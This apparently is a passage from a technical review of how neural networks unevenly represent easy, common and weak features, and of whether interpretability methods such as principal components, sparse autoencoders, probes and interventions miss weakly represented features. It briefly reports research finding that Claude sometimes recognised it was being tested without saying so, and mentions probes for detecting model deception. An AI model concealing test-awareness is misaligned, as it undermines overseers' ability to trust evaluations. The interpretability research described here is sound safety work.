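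$$M(i,c)=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_c+\gamma_{i,c}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is what both uses of "walk" share, $\beta_c$ is what all the verbs share, and $\gamma_{i,c}$ is what is specific to "walk" as a verb. They computed each part twice, from separate halves of the sentences, and counted only what the two results had in common, so that chance differences between sentences would not inflate the parts.

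They applied this to 78 words that are both nouns and verbs, and to 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. The six models had between 125 million and 1.4 billion weights. Three came from Pythia, a family trained on a large public collection of text, and the other three were trained on roughly as much language as a child encounters. The ranges below cover all six.

| Part of the activity | Share of the variance |
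|---|---|
| The word | 19–38% |
| Its grammatical class | 1–3% |
| The particular combination of word and class | 2–8% |
| The rest of the context | 56–72% |

A word's identity is an easy feature because the model receives it as input, while the word's class depends on the surrounding words. Identity therefore explains far more variance than class, as the easy feature did in the small networks, and this holds over a tenfold range of model sizes.

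Some of the gap arises because the word has 78 possible values and the class has only two. If all the distances were equal, the word's variance would be about twice the class's. But in the comparison of nouns and verbs, the word's part of the variance was at least eight times the class's in every model. The average squared distance between two words must therefore be at least four times the squared distance between the two classes.

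The figure for class also leaves out differences between noun and verb uses that vary from word to word, because a regression on class alone misses them, just as a regression on parity misses intermediate steps. Houghton and colleagues removed the shift that all the verbs share and then trained probes to tell each word's noun uses from its verb uses. In the largest Pythia model, the probes were still right 94% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the model marks class partly in a different way for each word. Including the combinations of word and class would raise the share for class to at most 11%, still well below the share for the word.

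The comparison fails, though, because the word plays a different role from the two features in the small networks, which were fully computed and each determined an output. At each position, the language model has to predict the next token, not repeat the current one. Much of the variance due to the word may therefore be unprocessed input that the residual connections have carried along, as in the encoders of the small transformers.

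Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks with one hidden layer on an artificial language in which they set how strongly the word, the class and the combination influenced the next token. All three strengths took the same set of values across the experiments, yet the word's part was the largest in the hidden layer at every width. Wider layers represented more of the combination. Because all three parts affect the same output, this experiment is closer to the basic experiment than the pretrained-model results are, but its networks are no larger than those in the basic experiment.

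### What language models learn first

In the perceptron, part of the easy feature's advantage came from learning order, so it matters whether language models also learn simple features first. Simplicity in text can be defined by degree, the number of words a pattern depends on jointly. A word that is common everywhere is a pattern of degree one, and a pair of words that go together is a pattern of degree two. Similarly, copying a digit has degree one and the parity of four digits has degree four.

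*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Rende and colleagues, which found that transformers learn low-degree interactions before high-degree ones. This is the closest parallel in language to learning copying before parity. *Position* describes related findings, including Saphra and Lopez's finding that representations of syntax develop before those of meaning. It also notes that a smooth fall in overall error can hide sudden improvements in particular skills, which researchers can see only by tracking different kinds of example separately.

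Gangavarapu and colleagues themselves analyse a simplified transformer without the usual nonlinear function in its attention mechanism, the part that lets one token draw on others. It receives pairs of numbers $x$ and $y$ related by a hidden rule and must predict the next $y$. Early in training, the weight $v$ that handles an input direction with variance $\lambda$ grows according to

$$\tau\,\frac{dv}{dt}=\lambda^2v^2$$

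where $\tau$ sets the time scale. Growing from $v_0$ to $v_1$ therefore takes a time of $\frac{\tau}{\lambda^2}\left(\frac1{v_0}-\frac1{v_1}\right)$. A direction with half the variance of another needs four times as long to make the same progress, and the model learns the directions one at a time, strongest first.

In this model, learning a direction early does not make it more dominant. With long inputs, the final weight is about $\lambda^{-1/3}$, so directions learned earlier end up with smaller weights. If two directions have input variances of 4 and 1, their variances after weighting are about 1.6 and 1, so the stronger direction keeps a smaller lead. The analysis covers features that differ in strength, not in the amount of computation they need, so it does not contradict the findings about parity.

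The evidence that learning order is the same across model sizes is weaker. Gangavarapu and colleagues briefly trained a small language model, recorded how its error fell on each example, and separated the examples it learned quickly from those it learned slowly. They then gave the slowly learned examples more weight when fine-tuning four other models, with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters, on mathematical problems. Accuracy improved by up to 18% in relative terms. This suggests that the examples a small model learns slowly are informative about larger models, but harder examples might help even if every model learned in a different order. *Position* also cites Tigges and colleagues, who tracked the internal mechanisms of language models across training and model sizes and found the same high-level mechanisms throughout.

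These studies make it likely that large models share one of the conditions that produced the bias in small networks. But none of them measured variance explained, so they can't show that the condition has the same effect in large models. ResNet-18's bias towards shape in the single-object pictures shows that it may not.

### Position in the text

A token's position in the text is a feature with a known value, and its contribution to the activity is easy to isolate. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, fed many texts of equal length to several models. They wrote the activity at position $t$ of text $c$ as

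$$h_{c,t}=\mu+\text{pos}_t+\text{ctx}_c+\text{resid}_{c,t}$$

where $\text{pos}_t$ is the average over all texts at that position and $\text{ctx}_c$ the average over all positions in that text, each minus the overall average $\mu$. Every text has a token at every position, so position and text are independent and their variances do not overlap.

The reported measure is the size of the position part relative to the whole, with each measured along its own strongest direction. Squaring this ratio gives the variance of the position part along its strongest direction divided by the variance along the layer's first principal component. The figures below are for web text, averaged over layers.

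| Model | Weights | How the model receives position | Relative size | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | A vector added to the input | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| BERT | 124 million | A vector added to the input | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| BLOOM | 560 million | A penalty on distant tokens in every layer | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | A rotation inside the attention mechanism of every layer | 0.14 | 0.02 |

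These figures are relative to the variance held by the first principal component, not the total variance. If that component held 40% of a layer's variance, the figure of 0.71 would mean that position's strongest direction held about 28%.

The table doesn't establish that position matters less in larger models, because the models differ in design as well as size. The two with the largest values add position directly to the input, where the residual connections can carry it forward, while the others bring it in only through attention. The values also depend on the text, since the figure for Llama 2 was 0.07 on Wikipedia articles and 0.21 on computer code.

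They vary even more between the layers of one model. In GPT-2, the relative size stayed above 0.97 for the first eight layers and fell to 0.08 after the last one. Song and Zhong suggest that the model no longer needs position at that point, because the final activity goes straight into the prediction. How much position a study finds in GPT-2 would thus depend heavily on which layer it measures.

Song and Zhong measured how strongly models represent position itself. Lampinen and colleagues found a different position bias in their small transformers, where position changed how strongly the decoder represented other features, with earlier answers explaining more variance. Testing for that effect in a language model would require measuring the same feature, such as tense, at early and late positions.

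### Word frequency

No study seems to report how much of the variance in a language model's representations is due to word frequency. Words differ so much in frequency that prevalence is the bias one might most expect to carry over from small networks. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which frequency affected the cosine similarity between word representations. Frequency therefore has some effect on the geometry, but cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it doesn't measure frequency's share of the variance.

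When the breakdown by Houghton and colleagues separates word from class, it gives each word the same weight, however often the word occurs. This removes the effect of word frequency, so the breakdown doesn't fill the gap.

Any figure for word frequency would also need correcting for the factor $p(1-p)$, which matters far more here than in the perceptrons. A word's frequency in natural text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word would contribute about 1,000 times as much variance as the ten-thousandth, even if both shifted the activity equally far. The corresponding ratio for the perceptrons' common and rare features was less than three.

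### A few extreme values

Many language models contain a few activations far larger than the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them in the Llama and Qwen families. They often exceed the usual scale by several orders of magnitude and occur only in the intermediate layers. They are linked to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention whatever the text is about.

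One such activation can dominate a layer's variance. In a layer of 4,096 units that each have a variance of 1, a unit that jumped to 1,000 on one token in 500 would add a variance of about 2,000, by the formula $p(1-p)d^2$. That would be a third of the layer's total. If the unit jumped to 10,000, the share would be 98%.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports this effect in real models. Activity in their middle layers concentrates in a few dominant directions, mainly because of extreme activation on the first token. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found more varied results when it counted how many principal components are needed to explain between 50% and 95% of each layer's variance. The number collapsed in the middle layers of some models, stayed stable in others, and declined smoothly in several, including Llama and Gemma. The results may differ because of the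 choice of tokens, since an analysis of words later in a sentence would miss an extreme value on the first token.

This has no obvious counterpart in the small networks. The closest parallel is the dominant component in large image classifiers, which also came from a small group of inputs. In both cases the variance is very uneven, but the cause is neither an easy feature nor a common one. The extreme values have a function in the attention mechanism that has little to do with the content of the text.

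Researchers deal with the problem in different ways, and the method affects the shares they report. Song and Zhong left out the first token. Houghton and colleagues divided each unit's activation by its standard deviation so that no unit could dominate. This is sensible, but it can also erase a representation bias. In the worked example with amplitudes of 3 and 1, if each feature has its own unit, the division gives both units a variance of 1 and removes the nine-to-one ratio between the features. If the features are spread over many units, the division changes the ratio much less. The shares of 19–38% for words and 1–3% for classes are therefore not comparable with the 50% and 5% in the perceptron.

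At the other extreme, some features that people care about are very weakly represented. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) compared a language model's activity on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the names were associated with Black or White people. The average difference was about 1% of the size of the activity itself, or about 0.01% when both are squared, as in a variance calculation. In absolute terms, the difference was far larger in the late layers than in the early ones. But it was about 1% of the activity both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked, so the rest of the activity must have grown at a similar rate.

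### Directions that reverse during a conversation

All these measurements assume that a feature's strength stays the same after it is measured. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found cases where it does not. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion weights, and looked for a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers.

To find it, they wrote yes-or-no questions on basic science and on the model's identity, balanced so that "yes" was correct as often as "no". They gave the model each question with each answer already filled in, and recorded its activity on the answer token. A logistic regression then learned to tell the factual answers from the others. For a new set of questions, they added up how much higher the regression scored the factual answer than the non-factual one:

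$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\big[s(q_i,a_i^{+})-s(q_i,a_i^{-})\big]$$

Here $s$ is the regression's score, and $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the factual and non-factual answers to question $q_i$. A negative margin means the non-factual answers now lie on the "factual" side.

When a prompt announced that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers, the margin turned negative. The direction might therefore have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to the regression's training data and used the resulting, more robust direction from then on.

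They then gave the model two long conversations written by other systems or people. In one, a language model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same throughout for general science questions but reversed for questions related to the conversation. The model's accuracy on the questions about chakras also fell from 78% without the conversation to 0% after it, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

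A conversation with Gemma itself had a similar effect, so the reversals did not depend on who had written the text. When a script had two models argue for and against their own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth with each speaker. Science fiction stories changed the margin much less, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations change with the role the model is playing, rather than reflecting a lasting change in its knowledge.

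The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-weight version. The researchers note that the smallest model may simply be worse at using a long context. They also saw the opposite-day reversal in Qwen3 14B, but could not test that model on the other conversations because it answered the questions about consciousness at chance level even without a conversation. The trend towards larger reversals in larger models is suggestive at best, since it is based on three sizes of one model family and two main conversations.

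This can distort measurements of variance. Let $f$ be $+1$ for factual answers and $-1$ for the rest, and let the activity along some direction be $3f$ at the start of a conversation and $-3f$ at the end. At either point, factuality contributes a variance of 9. If researchers pool equal numbers of examples from both points, the two effects cancel and factuality explains none of the variance in the regression, even though it is strongly represented at both points.

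A reversal along one fixed direction also does not prove that the model has stopped representing which answers are true. The model may represent this along another direction, which a new regression on examples from the conversation could reveal. Or the original direction may never have represented factuality. It may instead have represented something like what the current speaker would say, which matches the truth in most of the training questions and differs from it only in unusual conversations. This is another case of correlated features, and the opposite-day prompts break only one of the many correlations that could be responsible.

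The effects of interventions also varied with context. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the model's activity just before the answer, along a direction that normally makes it treat every statement as factual. After the conversation about chakras, the same shift made the model treat the related statements as non-factual. After the conversation about consciousness, the shift still worked as intended. So even when researchers test what a direction does, rather than measure how much variance it has, the result holds only for the contexts they tested.

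### A toy prediction that held in real models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies why larger models make smaller errors, and tests a prediction from a toy model on real language models. The toy model, like that of Guo and colleagues, compresses features of differing frequency into $m$ numbers, but Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay.

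With little superposition, the model stores only the most frequent features. Its error is the combined frequency of the ones it leaves out, so the benefit of a wider layer depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. If the feature of rank $i$ has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{1.2}$, for example, the error falls roughly as $1/m^{0.2}$, and doubling the width reduces it by only 13%. With strong superposition, the model stores everything, and the error comes from the overlap between features. For $n$ vectors of length one in $m$ dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least

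$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$$

which is close to $1/m$ when $n$ is much larger than $m$. Doubling the width should then halve the error, for a wide range of frequencies.

Liu and colleagues examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and took its vector from the last weight matrix, which converts the final activity into a score for every token. The average squared overlap between these vectors was roughly $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. The part of the error that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91}$, so doubling the width cut it by about 47%. The frequency of the $i$-th most common token was roughly proportional to $1/i$, and for that distribution weak superposition would predict hardly any benefit from width.

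Using tokens as the features avoids most of the obstacles to studying representation biases. The vocabulary lists every token, so researchers don't have to discover the features. They can count how often each token occurs and read its vector directly from the weights. Each token has exactly one output score, so all tokens have the same formal role. Open model families also come in many widths, and the theory's predictions are about width.

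However, vectors pointing in random directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so this agreement shows that the token vectors spread over all the available dimensions, but not that training arranged them in any special way. Wider models are also usually deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement must come from better processing in the layers, and that they cannot calculate how much.

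The overlap test also doesn't measure amplitude, because it scales every vector to length one. In the toy model with strong superposition, the most frequent features had the longest vectors, whereas Guo and colleagues found slightly smaller amplitudes for frequent features in their wide layers. Comparing token vector lengths with token frequencies in the same language models would show which toy model better matches them. This comparison would measure output weights rather than activity, and it could not test the effect of difficulty, because a token's output weight vector is the same whether the context makes the token easy or hard to predict.

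## Whether interpretability methods miss weakly represented features in large models

Researchers usually study a network through a simplified summary of its activity, such as a plot of its main directions of variation or a list of candidate features. If the summary leaves out whatever varies least, it may also leave out features that the network depends on. Lampinen and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks. Summaries of large models lose information too, but whether weak representation is the reason is much harder to tell.

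### Principal components and similarity comparisons

Lampinen and colleagues trained a perceptron to output both a copied digit, the easy feature, and parity, then kept only the first few principal components of its penultimate layer. With two components, the network still got the copied digit right every time, but its accuracy on parity stayed at chance until they kept at least four. The two outputs depend on only two directions in this layer, so the right two components would have been enough. When they removed the top components instead, accuracy held up better on parity than on the copied digit.

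A plot of the first two components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of parity. In networks that had learned more easy features, parity appeared only in later components. t-SNE, a plotting method designed to keep neighbouring points together, showed parity somewhat better when there was one easy feature, but also obscured it when there were enough easy features. A large model computes so many features that a two-dimensional plot must leave out most of them, including strongly represented ones.

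Comparisons between networks can mislead for a similar reason. In representational similarity analysis, researchers measure the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs in one network, do the same in a second network, and correlate the two lists. In the worked example with amplitudes of 3 and 1, leaving out the noise, the squared distance between two inputs is

$$36\,[f_1\text{ differs}]+4\,[f_2\text{ differs}]$$

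where each bracket is 1 if the inputs have different values of that feature and 0 otherwise. These distances have a correlation of 0.99 with those of a network that represents only $f_1$, and 0.11 with those of a network that represents only $f_2$. This fits the resemblance, mentioned earlier, between networks trained on both features and networks trained only on the easy one.

Lampinen and colleagues compared perceptrons trained on different pairs of features. Two networks that had both learned hard features could look less like each other than like a network that computed only easy ones. The pattern was similar with cosine distance, which is less sensitive to amplitude. Amplitude is only part of the explanation, because networks can also compute parity through different intermediate steps.

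This test is hard to repeat on large models because nobody knows exactly which functions two of them share. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) suggest that representation biases might help explain why Conwell and colleagues found that very different models match brain recordings about equally well. The models might all be matching the same simple or common features, or they might match because they compute similar things. The recordings alone cannot separate the two explanations.

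### Simplified transformers on harder data

A simplified version of a network can seem faithful until it is tested on harder inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to continue strings of nested brackets. Each token in an attention layer produces two vectors, a query and a key, and draws mostly on the tokens whose keys best match its query. They collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings, found the directions along which the vectors were largest, and projected the second layer's queries and keys onto the first few of those directions.

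With four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the original was almost always right, but the simplified network often gave different answers. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network failed at some nesting depths that were deeper than any in training and that the original handled correctly. Someone studying only the simplified network would have underestimated what the original had learned.

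The surviving directions captured coarse properties, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions between depths. An odd-or-even question was the hard feature for the perceptrons, but this one is easier because each bracket changes the depth by exactly one. Depth therefore alternates between odd and even along the string, and a network can get this property from a token's position.

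Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. When they reduced the queries and keys of one attention head (one of several parallel attention mechanisms in a layer) from 64 dimensions to 16, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions of such words in Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. This head appears to copy earlier text, which requires precise matching. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

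Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The harder cases may depend on features that explain little variance, or the directions may be wrong for the new data because the researchers computed them from familiar examples. A feature that hardly varies in the training strings will explain little variance there even if the network represents it strongly when it occurs. Computing the directions from the harder data would help to distinguish the two explanations, and the researchers expect it to narrow the gap in some cases.

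Simplifications that don't depend on variance can also fail. In another test, Friedman and colleagues forced each token to attend only to its single best match. The modified network matched the original closely except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Sparse autoencoders usually learn by minimising squared error, and Lampinen and colleagues expect this to favour features with high variance. A simple case shows how amplitude combines with other causes. Suppose a feature is present in a fraction $p$ of inputs and then adds a vector of length $a$ to the activity, in a direction that no other feature uses. The autoencoder can give the feature a dictionary entry, which has activation $z$ when the feature is present. To keep most entries inactive, a common design adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. The feature's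 average contribution to the training loss is then

$$p\left[(a-z)^2+\lambda z\right]$$

Without an entry, $z$ is zero and the contribution is $pa^2$. With one, the best activation is $z=a-\lambda/2$, provided that this is positive, and the entry lowers the loss by

$$p\left(a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

A dictionary with only $M$ entries has the lowest loss when those entries represent the $M$ features that reduce loss the most. The table gives the reductions for three invented features.

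| Feature | Prevalence $p$ | Amplitude $a$ | Reduction with no penalty | Reduction with $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and strong | 2.5% | 3 | 0.225 | 0.156 |
| Common and weak | 2.5% | 1 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Rare and strong | 0.1% | 3 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

With the penalty, the weak feature and the rare one are equally likely to go missing, so we can't tell from a feature's absence whether it is weak or rare. The penalty also puts the weak feature at a greater disadvantage, raising the ratio of the reductions for the two common features from 9 to 25. If $\lambda$ is 2 or more, the weak feature gets no entry however large the dictionary is.

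Real autoencoders behave less neatly because features correlate and share directions. Some designs also limit the number of active entries instead of penalising their sum. In these designs, a weak feature may have an entry that is set to zero whenever enough stronger features are present.

In language models, rarity alone could explain why dictionaries miss many concepts. If all features had the same amplitude, a dictionary would keep only the most frequent ones. If frequency were also inversely proportional to rank, as it roughly is for words, doubling the dictionary's size would only halve the frequency of the rarest feature it includes. A rare chemical or a small town could therefore be missing even if the model represented it as strongly as it represents water or London.

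Very large dictionaries reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes one with 16 million entries for GPT-4, and treats the recovery of expected features as a measure of quality separate from reconstruction. A recovery test can show that a concept is missing from the dictionary, but to attribute its absence to a representation bias, researchers would also need to know how often the concept occurred in the autoencoder's training text and how strongly it affected the model's activations.

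### How much activity stays unexplained

Another approach is to insert the autoencoder's reconstruction into the model and measure how much its predictions worsen. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that doing this at a single layer, with the best autoencoders of the time, usually made a language model predict text about as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate was based on how prediction error normally falls as training grows.

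Bushnaq also argued that standard scores understated the damage. A dictionary might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the prediction error by only a fraction of a unit. Much of a model's ability to predict text comes from common patterns, so losing many specialised features may barely affect the average error.

The damage suggests that some of the missing activity is not noise, but it does not show that whole features are missing. In the formula above, the penalty makes every activation too small by $\lambda/2$, so even a feature with its own entry is reconstructed inaccurately. Rare features, weak features and inaccurate amplitudes would all increase the error. Nearly unchanged predictions do not rule out missing features either, as with the ImageNet dictionary described earlier.

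### Dictionary features and linear probes

If a dictionary's entries correspond to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few of them should need less data and handle unfamiliar examples better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. The tests mainly used the activity of Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about nine billion weights. Linear probes and four other standard methods used this activity directly. The dictionary-based classifiers used 16 or 128 entries, those whose average activation differed most between the two answers.

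For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data, first without the dictionary-based classifiers and then with them. When training data were plentiful and balanced, they picked a dictionary-based classifier for only 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these classifiers to the choices slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or one answer was much more common than the other. In direct comparisons, a dictionary-based classifier also did not beat an ordinary linear probe when some training labels were wrong. The linear probe generally did better on eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language.

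These results show that the dictionaries lost or obscured usable information, but Kantamneni and colleagues did not measure how much variance each concept explained. Some of their other findings bear on the possible causes:

- Dictionary size mattered little between 16,000 and one million entries, which makes a shortage of entries an unlikely main cause.
- Dictionaries with more active entries per input did better. This points to the sparsity limit, but does not exclude low variance, because a looser limit helps weak features most.
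- Some classifiers used misleading entries. In a task about recognising the phrase "living room", keeping only the most relevant of eight entries improved the score on the altered examples by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The improvement was 0.052 in a task about logical entailment.

The concept may also have been rare in the text used to train the autoencoder. A test set with equal numbers of both answers does not show how often the concept occurred in that text.

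Researchers may also lose the information when they choose which dictionary entries to use. Suppose one entry counts how many of two binary digits $X$ and $Y$ are 1, and another is active only when both are. The exclusive or of $X$ and $Y$ equals the first entry minus twice the second. But the average count is 1 whether the exclusive or is true or false, so selecting entries by their average differences would reject the first entry. The second entry alone gives at most 75% accuracy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), which studies how models represent whether a question is answerable, searches for combinations of entries rather than ranking them once. Because it builds those combinations from the 500 best single entries, it could still miss an entry that is useful only together with others. In both studies, a feature could seem to be missing even though the dictionary contained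 everything needed to compute it.

### Text descriptions, output effects and single neurons

Several newer methods replace the dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an explanation is good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Training therefore probably still favours the features that make activations vary most, because mentioning a weak feature would barely improve the reconstruction. The method did reveal cases in which Claude recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. These cases show that the descriptions can include important features, but not how many they omit.

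The Jacobian lens instead reads out the concepts represented in a layer from the effects of small changes in its activity, averaged over many positions in text. In the worked example, if later weights make up for the small amplitude of $f_2$, a method based on effects can give $f_2$ as much weight as $f_1$. Averaging may still hide a feature that matters only in unusual contexts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the method by fitting separate effects to different clusters of activity and combining them. Their version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but the combination mainly discarded clusters that gave poor results rather than adapting the lens to each context.

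Other researchers have returned to studying individual neurons. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers were wrong to believe they had to untangle networks before studying them. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on the cutoff for weak activations.

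Studying neurons directly avoids the autoencoder's training objective, but could introduce the same bias in another way. In the perceptron, a label based on a unit's strongest activity might reflect only the easy feature, even if the unit also carried information about parity. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by the passages that activated them most. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers may have picked up weaker signals, or benefited from combining many units and from the labels.

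Weak activity seems to matter little on average. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports the company Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a language model's prediction error by only 2.9%. As with dictionaries, a small average increase in error can hide larger increases on particular inputs. Friedman and colleagues cite Hooker and colleagues' finding that, in image models, removing weights reduced accuracy mainly on a subset of images, many of which people also found difficult.

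### Whether causal interventions solve the problem

Researchers can test a candidate feature without relying on variance by changing it inside the network and seeing what happens to the output, as Lampinen and colleagues did with parity. The 2024 study also discusses a related proposal by Sexton and Love, who argued that variance is a poor guide to importance. They replaced a model's activity with activity predicted from brain recordings and checked whether the model still worked.

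In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues agree that interventions give much stronger evidence, but object that researchers must first decide what to change. Researchers often choose candidates with principal components, regressions or clustering, all of which can overlook weak features. An intervention can then confirm that those candidates matter without revealing what else does. The paper compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, and warns that a whole field could concentrate on the features easiest to detect.

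A strong intervention can also hide other causes. If either of two internal signals is enough to make a model refuse a request, strongly amplifying the first will produce a refusal every time, and the experiment won't reveal the second. Lampinen and colleagues cite Mueller's work on this problem, known as causal preemption.

The objection applies less to experiments that keep the suspected features and remove everything else. If the network then fails, something is missing, even if nobody knows what. For example, when only two principal components of the perceptron are kept, its parity output falls to chance. But such a test covers only the behaviour that researchers measure. Friedman and colleagues' four-dimensional transformer would have passed if tested only on familiar strings. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, across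 varied conditions, before judging an explanation of its activity complete. This is simple for a network with two outputs but harder for a language model, which can respond to an almost unlimited range of text.

A feature may not be visible in any simple form. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The calculation uses information that no ordinary probe could read from the intermediate steps. They note that such calculations are usually very slow, and suggest that such practical limits may push neural networks towards simpler representations.

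### A shift towards narrower goals

Two prominent research groups have moved away from trying to explain everything inside a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, favours problems where progress can be measured over ambitious reverse-engineering. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how those parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team was prioritising safety work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

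Neither change is evidence of a representation bias in large models. Lindsey mainly cites practical needs, such as investigating unwanted behaviour and monitoring models that increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Missing features are less of an obstacle to these narrower goals in some cases. To detect a known kind of deception, researchers can train a probe on labelled examples, and the probe can succeed even if the relevant feature explains very little variance. They have no labelled examples of misbehaviour that nobody has anticipated, so they have to rely on methods that propose features.
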